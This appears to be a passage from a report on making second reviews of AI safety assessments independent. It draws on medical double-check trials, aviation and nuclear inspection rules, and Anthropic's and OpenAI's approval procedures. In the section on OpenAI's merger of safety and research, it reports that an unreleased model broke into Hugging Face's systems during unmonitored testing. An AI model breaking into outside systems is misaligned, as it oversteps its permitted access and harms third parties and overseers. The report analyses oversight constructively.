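Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated patient. According to Koyama and colleagues, 9 per cent noticed a wrong dose when required to do a single check, compared with 33 per cent when required to do a double check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. Nurses also caught both errors more often with independent checks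 than with primed ones.

If one nurse catches a wrong dose 9 per cent of the time, two working independently should catch it about 17 per cent of the time, but the pairs caught it 33 per cent of the time. The likely reason is that the experimenters used a different drug in each group. The double-checked drug was insulin, which nurses know to be dangerous, so they may have been more alert to it even without a double-check rule. Chance may also have played a part, because there were so few pairs. The trial is better evidence that a second check can help than of how much it helps.

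In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, objected to the pessimistic reading of this research. It thinks hospitals should use independent checks selectively. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists earlier studies in which second checkers caught between 15 and 95 per cent of errors. The 15 per cent comes from a simulation in which nurses used a checklist and had to notice that a medicine was for the wrong patient. They caught 80 per cent when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, so the second checker's task seems to matter more than simply having a second checker.

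### A later trial of independent checks

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a larger trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026, addresses most of these weaknesses. The investigators observed 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 simulated two-hour sessions, with two nurses in each. Each nurse used both single checking and independent double-checking, in random order, and the investigators planted errors that gave 640 chances to catch one. Nurses caught 66.3 per cent of the errors with single checking and 77.7 per cent with double-checking. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

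These figures allow a rough estimate of how dependent the two nurses' checks were. A nurse checking alone missed 33.7 per cent of the errors, so two independent nurses should have missed 11.4 per cent. The pairs missed 22.3 per cent, almost exactly the 22.5 per cent given by the formula for high dependence. The close match is partly luck, since the formula assumes that each nurse tries as hard in a pair as alone. Still, even in a trial where the nurses were told to check separately, the second nurse reduced missed errors by only about half as much as an independent check would have.

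Experience made a large difference. Nurses with at least five years' experience missed 36.8 per cent of errors alone and 17.5 per cent when double-checking, close to what moderate dependence would predict. Less experienced nurses missed 27 per cent alone and 33 per cent when double-checking. Dependence cannot explain that increase, because even fully dependent checkers would miss no more as a pair than one of them would alone. Reduced effort could explain it, but so could chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. The study did find reduced effort among early-career nurses, who caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers and knew that someone else would look next.

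The investigators concluded that hospitals might do better to strengthen single checks than to require two nurses everywhere. This may not carry over to AI safety review, because a nurse compares a label with a chart in a few minutes and there is a right answer, while a reviewer of an AI model may spend a week deciding whether a test could have detected anything. Still, the trial provides no evidence that two inexperienced reviewers are safer than one experienced reviewer with enough time.

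A second person can miss an error even when checking the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double-check during practice emergencies. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step containing the error and passed it.

Emergency doctors seem to have benefited more from checking one another. In a randomised trial summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, systematic cross-checking between two physicians significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses. ACEP Now's *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* notes that emergency doctors commonly handle patients alone and have to decide quickly with incomplete information.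 A second doctor may suspect a different diagnosis, whereas a second nurse usually compares the same label with the same chart. A second reviewer of an AI model can also form a different view, provided they do more than confirm the first reviewer's list.

### Two people and one automated aid

Two reviewers may also fail together because they rely on the same tool. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-student crews on a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid told them when something needed attention and what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught all 12 mistakes by checking the gauges and map.

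On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Having an aid did make a large difference in a separate experiment with similar tasks, where students missed an average of 2.44 of six such events with an aid and 0.18 without one.

The experiment was an imperfect test of adding a second person, because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. Second reviewers in real companies usually have other work too, though. A parallel study with trained pilots found the same over-reliance in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

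Teaching students about the two typical mistakes, overlooking what the aid overlooks and obeying it when it is wrong, reduced only the second. These students followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events the aid did not announce. Neither telling students that they must verify each instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it significantly reduced either mistake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research, concludes, however, that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, in individuals or in teams.

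Safety teams often use software to score transcripts and flag the worrying ones. If two reviewers both start with the flagged transcripts, they will miss whatever the software missed. At least one of them should read a random sample of transcripts from the full logs before looking at the flags.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he described three ways that posting more guards at nuclear facilities could backfire. An additional guard might be a thief's accomplice and help defeat the others, so that one cause disables several safeguards. Guards who know that others are on watch may be less watchful themselves. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, which offset the added safety.

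One reply to Sagan's argument is that it applies only to dependent checks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes the underlying point about machines. Hardware parts that wear out fail more or less independently, so a spare makes the whole much more reliable. But a spare may share a design flaw with the original, so redundancy helps only to the extent that failures are independent. By this reasoning, Sagan's argument is a reason to choose a second check carefully rather than do without one.

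The reply works well for common causes, which are a form of dependence, but less well for reduced effort. Two reviewers who each relax because the other exists may still miss different faults, so their errors can be statistically independent even though both perform worse than before. If each reviewer would miss 10 per cent of faults working alone, and their errors are independent, their miss rates would have to more than triple before the pair did worse than one of them alone. The nurses' trial suggests that people relax much less than that, but the reduced effort would still lose the developer much of what it is paying for.

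Independence does not protect against Sagan's third mechanism. Suppose a developer adds an excellent independent reviewer, and the share of faults that review misses falls from 10 to 1 per cent. Reassured, its managers cut the time for testing and repairs before review, and ten times as many faults reach the reviewers. As many faults then get through as before, and the developer has a second salary to pay. To guard against this, it can fix the amount of testing and the pass marks before it appoints the second reviewer, and require a separate decision to change them.

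Adding a reviewer can also create a security risk in AI companies. Every reviewer who can use a version of a model that does not refuse dangerous requests is another person who could copy or misuse it, however independent their judgement is. A second reviewer who can do the job from transcripts should not have access to that version.

### Making a second review more independent

A developer can estimate how dependent its reviewers are by planting known faults in old reports and recording separately what each reviewer catches. If it plants 40 faults and each reviewer misses ten, independent reviewers should have only two or three misses in common. If they have six in common, the second reviewer has missed 60 per cent of what the first missed, which is close to high dependence. Forty faults give only a rough estimate, and some of them need to be hard to catch. Separate records also show each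 reviewer that their own catches count, which may reduce the temptation to leave the work to the other.

Giving the reviewers separate evidence is the most direct way to lower the dependence between them. If a test produces 1,000 transcripts and only one shows the model doing something dangerous, two reviewers who read the same 200 have a 20 per cent chance of seeing it. If they read different sets of 200, the chance rises to 40 per cent, but only one person judges each transcript. As a compromise, the reviewers might read mostly different transcripts and share a few of the most important.

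The second reviewer should also reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. The Sydney hospital's experience suggests that a written instruction to do this isn't enough. It is safer if the computer system hides the first opinion until the second reviewer has filed one, and if nobody sends the report with a note saying it looks fine and only needs a signature. Koyama and colleagues point out that a checker who knows whose work it is may trust it because of that person's experience or qualifications. Hiding the verdict doesn't prevent this in a team of two reviewers, where each knows who the other is, so it may help to have the junior reviewer file first and to require both to write down why if they withdraw an objection.

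Reviewers who use different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart, but they all started from the same specification and wrote the same kind of program. Similarly, a shared checklist will help two reviewers find the faults it lists, as the prompt about the patient's identity did for the nurses, but both will probably miss the faults it leaves out. The developer could give the checklist to one reviewer, who goes through the evaluators' method step by step, and have the other start from the report's conclusion and try to prove it wrong. If the evaluators concluded that the model cannot carry out an attack unaided, the second reviewer would spend a few days trying to get it to do so, with tools and instructions that the evaluators had not used.

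## Who signs off, and to whom reviewers report

A reviewer who finds a serious fault can stop a model only if the rules give her a veto or someone with authority accepts her argument. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, reviewers advise and senior executives decide. The two sets of rules differ on how many executives must agree and on what the board hears from the reviewers.

### Anthropic's two signatures

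Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes one describing how dangerous its models could be, what it has done to reduce the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and usually also consults trusted outsiders. The report and these comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the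 internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

The drafters may revise the report in response to a comment, but the policy doesn't require them to. A critic who fails to persuade them can still reach the approvers and the directors, who receive the comments themselves. But the directors see the comments only after the approval, so a director who shares the critic's worry has to get the decision reversed. That is harder than withholding consent, especially if the company has already promised the model to customers.

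The procedure is stricter when Anthropic's case depends heavily on a comparison with its competitors. For example, if a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, the company might argue that releasing it adds little danger because a rival already sells an equally capable one. The board and the trust would then both have to approve the Risk Report. The extra approval is sensible because every developer could make this argument by pointing to the others, while the total danger grew. But the policy requires it only when the comparison plays a "major role", and doesn't specify who judges that. The two executives will usually face the question first, and they can no longer decide alone if they answer yes.

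Risk Reports don't accompany each new model, so the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving individual development and release decisions, based on Anthropic's risk assessments. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it also publishes an analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an analysis for a model that only its staff use. The period starts when the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developer's intentions or by automating research. Employees could be using the model for weeks before the analysis appears. Anthropic has to explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a weak compensating control because the same officer approves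 both the decision and the report.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group. For each release that the framework covers, the group reads the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and sends a recommendation with reasons to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

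This rule has a good reason behind it, since a group that could delay a release indefinitely could block it without having been given a veto. But the rule also lets leadership go ahead when the group would have objected the next day. OpenAI could prevent indefinite delays with a narrower rule, such as letting leadership proceed if the group hasn't answered within ten days.

Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it may renew. OpenAI chose short terms to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. However, a member who opposes a release knows that the executive she is opposing will soon decide whether she stays. A nonrenewable three-year term would also bring in new people, without giving members that reason to hold back.

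OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision. To use this power well, the directors need to know when the reviewers and the executives disagreed. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't guarantee that it will receive every recommendation. The committee could fix this by requiring a report each time leadership departs from the reviewers' advice.

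On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of dangerous capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. It linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, so it was still applying that version to Astra.

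OpenAI has also called for safety checks earlier in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company said it was working on a framework for this.

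OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments. Once its own staff use a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, the company also has to protect against large-scale misuse. These safeguards don't determine who decides whether a model may move from one stage to the next.

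| | Anthropic, ordinary case | Anthropic, case based largely on competitors | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal experts | Internal experts | Staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards |
| Who challenges | Other staff and usually outside experts | Other staff and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group, which may seek outside opinions |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with the approval of the board and the trust | Chief executive or a designated person |
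| Who can overrule | The policy names nobody, though a board can normally overrule its executives | The board or the trust, by refusing approval | The board |
| Who learns of the decision | The board and the trust, after approval, and staff through the Risk Report | The board and the trust, before approval, and staff through the Risk Report | The board committee, through its access to the process, and staff who request a summary |

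Google DeepMind and Meta have been less specific. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left it to "appropriate" corporate bodies to approve the response to a dangerous capability, and gave three internal councils as examples. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, of the same month, let a leadership team decide whether to approve a model. An outsider can't tell from this wording whose objection would be enough to stop a release.

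### One officer with six duties

Besides approving models, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, oversees its implementation, including whether the company has the resources for it, and receives reports of violations. The approver in the hypothetical twelve-person team had no other duties, so that she would never have to judge her own work.

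Suppose the officer decides that a new model is not "significantly more capable" than the last one, so that it needs no published analysis, and then approves its release. An employee who thinks this reading is wrong may find that the same officer handles complaints about the policy. But an officer who knows the policy in detail and has a say over resources can refuse to approve a model until the team that monitors it has enough people. If Anthropic split these duties between two people, each might need the other's cooperation to act.

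Anthropic offsets the combination in several ways. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can send the report to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. The board also receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate, so the officer can't hide a report from the board by dismissing it. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps those who have doubts but aren't ready to accuse anyone.

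These routes work better against broken rules than against poor judgement. If the officer follows every step but approves a model on weak evidence, an employee has no breach to report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Showing the reasoning to many people protects better against poor judgement. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final Risk Report, and any of them might notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

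The officer can't change the policy alone either. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer can still change how the policy works in practice by interpreting it, so it would help to record each important interpretation and send it to the board before the first decision that relies on it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar mix of duties. It oversees the design of the framework, reviews proposed changes to it and uses it to judge models. If the framework leaves out a danger, the group's reviews may leave it out too. Outside experts could help, but the framework lets the group decide whether to consult them on the evidence it receives.

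### Testing a reviewer's position

Banking supervisors have a useful test for whether a reviewer can do more than comment. Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model may benefit from a mistake in it. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance never bound AI developers, but they can use the test even if supervisors have since revised it.

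A developer can judge a reviewer's incentives by writing down who sets her pay, who decides on her next post, and what those people lose if she objects. A bonus tied to the release date is an obvious conflict of interest. A conflict is harder to spot when her manager has no stake in the model but will soon need a favour from someone who does. Company shares can also matter, since a delayed release may lower their value for every reviewer who holds them.

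A reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as skill to be competent. An expert in cyberattacks who receives only a two-page summary can't challenge the test it describes. Planting known faults in old reports, as described earlier, shows what a reviewer can find with the evidence and time she normally gets.

A reviewer's influence is easiest to judge from her past objections. The developer can take her last ten objections and record whether each led to a new test, a stronger safeguard, a delay or nothing. If none led to a change, either she has little influence or her objections were poor. If a reviewer has never objected, there is no such evidence of her influence, and her approval shouldn't reassure anyone much.

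By this test, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is strongest on competence. It can request deeper evaluations of models that may be near the Critical level and seek outside opinions on the evidence. It also has some influence, because OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, so the board can later see if an executive ignored a recommendation. It is weakest on incentives, because the executive who receives its advice decides whether its members are reappointed.

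Anthropic employees who comment on a draft Risk Report also have some influence, since their comments reach the board. Their incentives are mixed because they work for the company whose report they are criticising. The company does promise not to retaliate against those who report breaches of the policy, and not to bind staff to agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic forbids outside reviewers to have any financial interest in the company, a condition its own staff could hardly meet.

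To be effective, a reviewer must find faults, report them and get the approver to act. Suppose she finds 90 per cent of serious faults, reports every one, and persuades the approver to act half the time. Her work then stops 45 per cent of serious faults. If she found every fault, this would rise only to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that the approver had to fix each fault she reported or give the board written reasons for not doing so, and that this led to action in 80 per cent of cases. Her work would then stop 72 per cent of serious faults, even if she still found only 90 per cent of them.

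### Safety teams under a head of research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems. Glaese was already head of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend (Gizmodo, *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team that month, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

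In the memo, Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them much more often. This pace is the best argument for the merger. When training took a year, a safety team could wait for a finished model and still have time to ask for changes. If a new version arrives every few weeks, the important choices, such as what to reward during training and what to monitor, may have been made before an outside reviewer reads the report. A safety leader who helps plan the research can influence those choices while they are still easy to change.

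The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows what early influence might achieve. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power a run needs. A leader in charge of both safety and research could plan for the extra computing power from the beginning, whereas a separate safety team would have to persuade the researchers to give it up.

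Critics can use the same 20 per cent to argue the opposite. The leader who has to find the extra computing power also has to deliver research results, so she has a reason to believe that a particular run doesn't need monitoring. If her safety staff disagree, they have to go to someone above her. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, identifies that person as Chen, the head of research. A dispute between safety and research would then end with Chen, unless somebody took it to the chief executive or the board. The newsletter argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

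The disagreement is partly about how much each arrangement affects the problems reviewers find, report and get corrected. The invented figures below illustrate how either arrangement could work better.

| | Reviewer inside research | Reviewer outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Faults she finds, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Share of those she reports | 60% | 95% |
| Share of reported faults that the company corrects | 90% | 50% |
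| Faults corrected, out of 100 | 43 | 29 |

The inside reviewer finds more faults because she knows the work, and colleagues listen to her, but she reports only 60 per cent of what she finds. With these figures, the company still corrects more faults than it would with the outside reviewer. The advantage disappears if the inside reviewer reports fewer than about 40 per cent of the faults she finds. It also disappears if the company gives the outside reviewer more authority, so that it corrects 80 per cent of the faults she reports. The company would then correct about 46 faults, slightly more than with the inside reviewer.

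An inside reviewer has little reason to hide a fault that takes an afternoon to repair, but a strong reason to play down one that would delay a release by two months. If serious faults take longer to repair, the ones she doesn't report will tend to be the most dangerous, and counting corrected faults will make the inside arrangement look better than it is.

Giving different duties different reporting lines resolves much of the disagreement. People who design safeguards and monitoring need early influence, and they can report to a head of research because they don't check anyone else's conclusions. Evaluators also benefit from being close to the researchers, who can tell them how a model might hide an ability. Reviewers must be able to contradict all of these people, so they could report to a risk officer outside research who would decide their pay and promotion. They could still attend the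 same planning meetings and read the same training records.

OpenAI's merger did not by itself change the formal decision rights in its framework. The Safety Advisory Group still advises the company's leadership, and the board can still reverse a decision. But the group depends on reports from staff, and if those staff answer to research, any slant will already be in the evidence the group receives. The framework's membership rules don't require anyone in the group to come from outside research. One partial safeguard is the access OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed this access but considered it less than the company had promised.

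The Hugging Face breach happened in the same month as the merger, so it reveals little about how the new structure works and can't show which side is right. The reorganisation was still under way in mid-August, when Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a description in Wired that called it messy. Better evidence would be a record of safety objections from before and after the merger, including the stage at which staff raised each one and what the company did about it. Objections should come earlier and change more plans if the company is right, whereas the critics' case implies fewer objections to the models that matter most commercially.

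### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's code of practice takes a position on this dispute. Its Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who may not also be responsible for research or product development.
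- **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole process is adequate, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseeing body.

The last three correspond closely to the three lines model. Under the code, a developer who divides responsibility this way is presumed to have met this part of the commitment, and smaller companies have lighter arrangements. Developers must also give the people in these posts enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive who monitors risk but has to ask the head of research for computing power to rerun a test doesn't have the resources the code requires.

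On these terms, a vice-president of research and safety could own the risk but not be the executive who monitors it, so OpenAI would need someone else in that post to benefit from the presumption. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it complies, does not name such an executive. For the EU, it makes a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the code, and gives oversight to that company's board. It mentions legal and compliance reviews but no head of internal audit. OpenAI may have filled these posts without saying so publicly, and a regulator or customer could reasonably ask who holds them.

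A subsidiary's board may also have limited influence over its parent company. The Irish directors could presumably keep a model off the European market, but they are poorly placed to stop the parent from training it or using it in California. The parent's board matters more for those decisions.

OpenAI published this summary on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The heads of safety systems and preparedness are among those it allows to propose changes. By the end of August, one of those posts had a temporary holder, and the company and the press disagreed about whether the other's team still existed. The legal department, which oversees changes to the summary, should therefore check the list of posts after every reorganisation rather than wait for the yearly assessment OpenAI has promised.

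California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework describing, among other things, the internal governance that ensures they follow it, and how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively themselves. The law does not require different people to do the assessing, reviewing and approving, so a company could comply by accurately describing an arrangement in which one executive does all three.

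Outsiders can still hold a company to what it discloses, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. A developer that claims to have an independent reviewer and then moves that reviewer under the head of research has to consider whether the claim is still true. According to OpenAI's own summary, the company publishes material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

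The Californian law also requires large developers to give certain employees who work on safety an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. Officers and directors must receive these reports at least once a quarter, but a report that alleges wrongdoing by one of them need not go to that person. If the same person approves models and handles complaints about them, the company is therefore legally required to have a way for complaints to bypass that person.

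## How nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and drug making keep checks independent

AI developers largely decide for themselves how independent their reviewers are. In the United States, regulators of nuclear power, aviation and drug making have written minimum conditions for independence into law, and NASA adopted its own after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Accidents and investigations have since exposed weaknesses in all four fields.

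### Nuclear power: freedom from cost and schedule

Appendix B to the US reactor licensing rules, which dates from 1970, covers the equipment that prevents nuclear accidents or limits their consequences. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations requires a plant's owner to have quality assurance staff who verify that safety-related work was done correctly. These staff need enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and confirm that the solutions have been carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

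Appendix B lets the owner choose its own structure. It does not require a separate budget for quality assurance, and an executive who answers for the schedule may still be somewhere above the quality staff in the reporting line. But under any structure, the person responsible for quality assurance at a site must have direct access to the managers they need to reach. The equivalent in an AI company would be a reviewer who can take an objection straight to the chief executive, even if her own manager would rather wait.

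Appendix B also requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, although both may work for the same organisation. They can review it, repeat the calculations by a different or simpler method, or run tests. If they rely on testing alone, they must test a prototype under the worst conditions the design allows for. Inspectors must not have done the work they inspect. An owner can also set hold points, where work must stop until the owner's representative has inspected the job and agreed that it may continue. A hold point makes sense just before a step that would hide a mistake, such as pouring concrete over a weld.

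*Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, in CustomsMobile's copy, requires inspection records to identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and any action taken on deficiencies. Auditors then check the whole programme, and they must not have direct responsibilities in the areas they audit. The managers of those areas receive the audit results, which is a weaker arrangement than having internal auditors report to the board.

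The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can enforce all this because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. An applicant must describe its quality assurance programme and remains responsible for it even if contractors carry it out.

These rules did not prevent major quality problems in the plants US utilities built in the following years. Congress asked for a study, and Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984) reported the results in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*. According to the summary in the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, the root cause was that some utilities' managers had failed, or been unable, to control every aspect of their projects. Quality staff can report that kind of problem but can't run the project for the managers. The study also faulted the NRC's own licensing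 and inspection.

The NRC is now loosening some of these arrangements. In July 2026, NRC (2026) proposed an optional quality assurance framework closer to international standards. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that it would remove the commission's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts who review reactor safety for the commission. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will do only the reviews the NRC considers legally required, and will lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman welcomed it, and a narrower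 remit may help the members concentrate on new designs. But the body under review has decided what its reviewers look at. AI executives who can't overrule a review group might get much the same result by shortening the list of models it reviews.

### Checking apart and checking side by side

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, describes two kinds of second check in its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). In independent verification, the second person checks the result alone after the work is finished. In concurrent verification, two people work together, and the second checks each action before and during it. An earlier guide, DOE (1993), calls the concurrent method "concurrent dual verification" and states that the verifier should still observe or confirm the operation independently.

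Whether a second person should check work later or as it is done depends mainly on how quickly a mistake does harm. If an operator leaves a valve on a backup pump shut, a colleague who checks it an hour later can open it before anyone needs the pump. The colleague should go alone, because the operator might point out the wrong valve. But an operator who connects a temporary wire to the wrong terminals may shut down critical equipment at once, so both people should first identify the right terminals for themselves and agree on the action, and the second should then watch the first carry it out. They may also have to work together when the result is hard to check later, such as the exact setting of a partly open valve.

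Concurrent verification is faster but somewhat less independent, because it primes the second person much as the Sydney nurses primed each other. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) has assessors confirm that independent verifications are "truly performed independently".

An AI developer needs both methods. Two operators should work side by side when they copy a model's files to another machine, delete logs or open an internet connection during a test, because nobody can reliably undo these steps. A reviewer who reads transcripts or judges a test's design should work apart from the evaluator, since a mistake in this work does no harm until someone acts on the report. A test environment's isolation needs independent verification before the run, and concurrent verification if an engineer has to change the network while the model is active.

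### Airline maintenance: inspectors whom production can't overrule

US airlines must list the maintenance jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* calls the checks on these jobs "required inspections". Nobody may inspect their own work. An inspector must have the right certificate and training, and must be under the control of an inspection unit during the inspection. The wording would allow a mechanic to inspect a colleague's work if the inspection unit, not the maintenance supervisor, is in charge of the mechanic at the time.

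The airline also keeps a list of inspectors by name and job title, with the inspections each may perform, and tells each inspector in writing the limits of their authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can ask to see the list. A similar list in an AI company might authorise one reviewer for cybersecurity tests and another for tests of biological knowledge, which would stop a manager from sending a report to whichever reviewer was free.

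An airline's procedures must prevent a maintenance manager from overruling an inspector. Only the inspector's superiors in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may do so. Inspection is therefore independent only below that shared manager, and the regulation doesn't specify how senior the manager must be. The manager could be a vice-president at a large airline who rarely hears about individual aircraft, or someone at a small airline who promised to have the aircraft ready by morning. OpenAI's merger of safety and research raises the same problem, because someone below the chief executive now oversees both.

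A separate rule covers maintenance on twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any airport, because the second engine is no protection if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The airline should avoid working on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit. If it can't, it must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both. Either way, it must then test the work. An AI developer can apply this to safeguards that are meant to back each other up. If one evaluator tests both the filter on dangerous requests and the monitor meant to catch what the filter misses, a single wrong assumption can spoil both tests.

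The FAA can order an airline to correct an inadequate inspection programme. It also holds the airline responsible for maintenance that other companies do, and requires an updated list of those companies every month. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Anthropic would have been responsible for verifying Irregular's test environments, regardless of what each company believed the other was doing.

Inspection fails if inspectors don't know there is anything to inspect. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. They had made no record of removing it, so nobody called for an inspection of the refitted panel. Factories follow different rules from airlines, but any check that starts with the worker's own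 paperwork has the same weakness. In an AI company, operators' logs should trigger a review whenever someone changes a test, even if that person doesn't report the change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: checkers on the manufacturer's payroll

Before an airline can buy a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to certify the design. US law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who make findings on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The FAA delegates because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and because it would need far more staff to examine every part itself.

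Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and none told the FAA.

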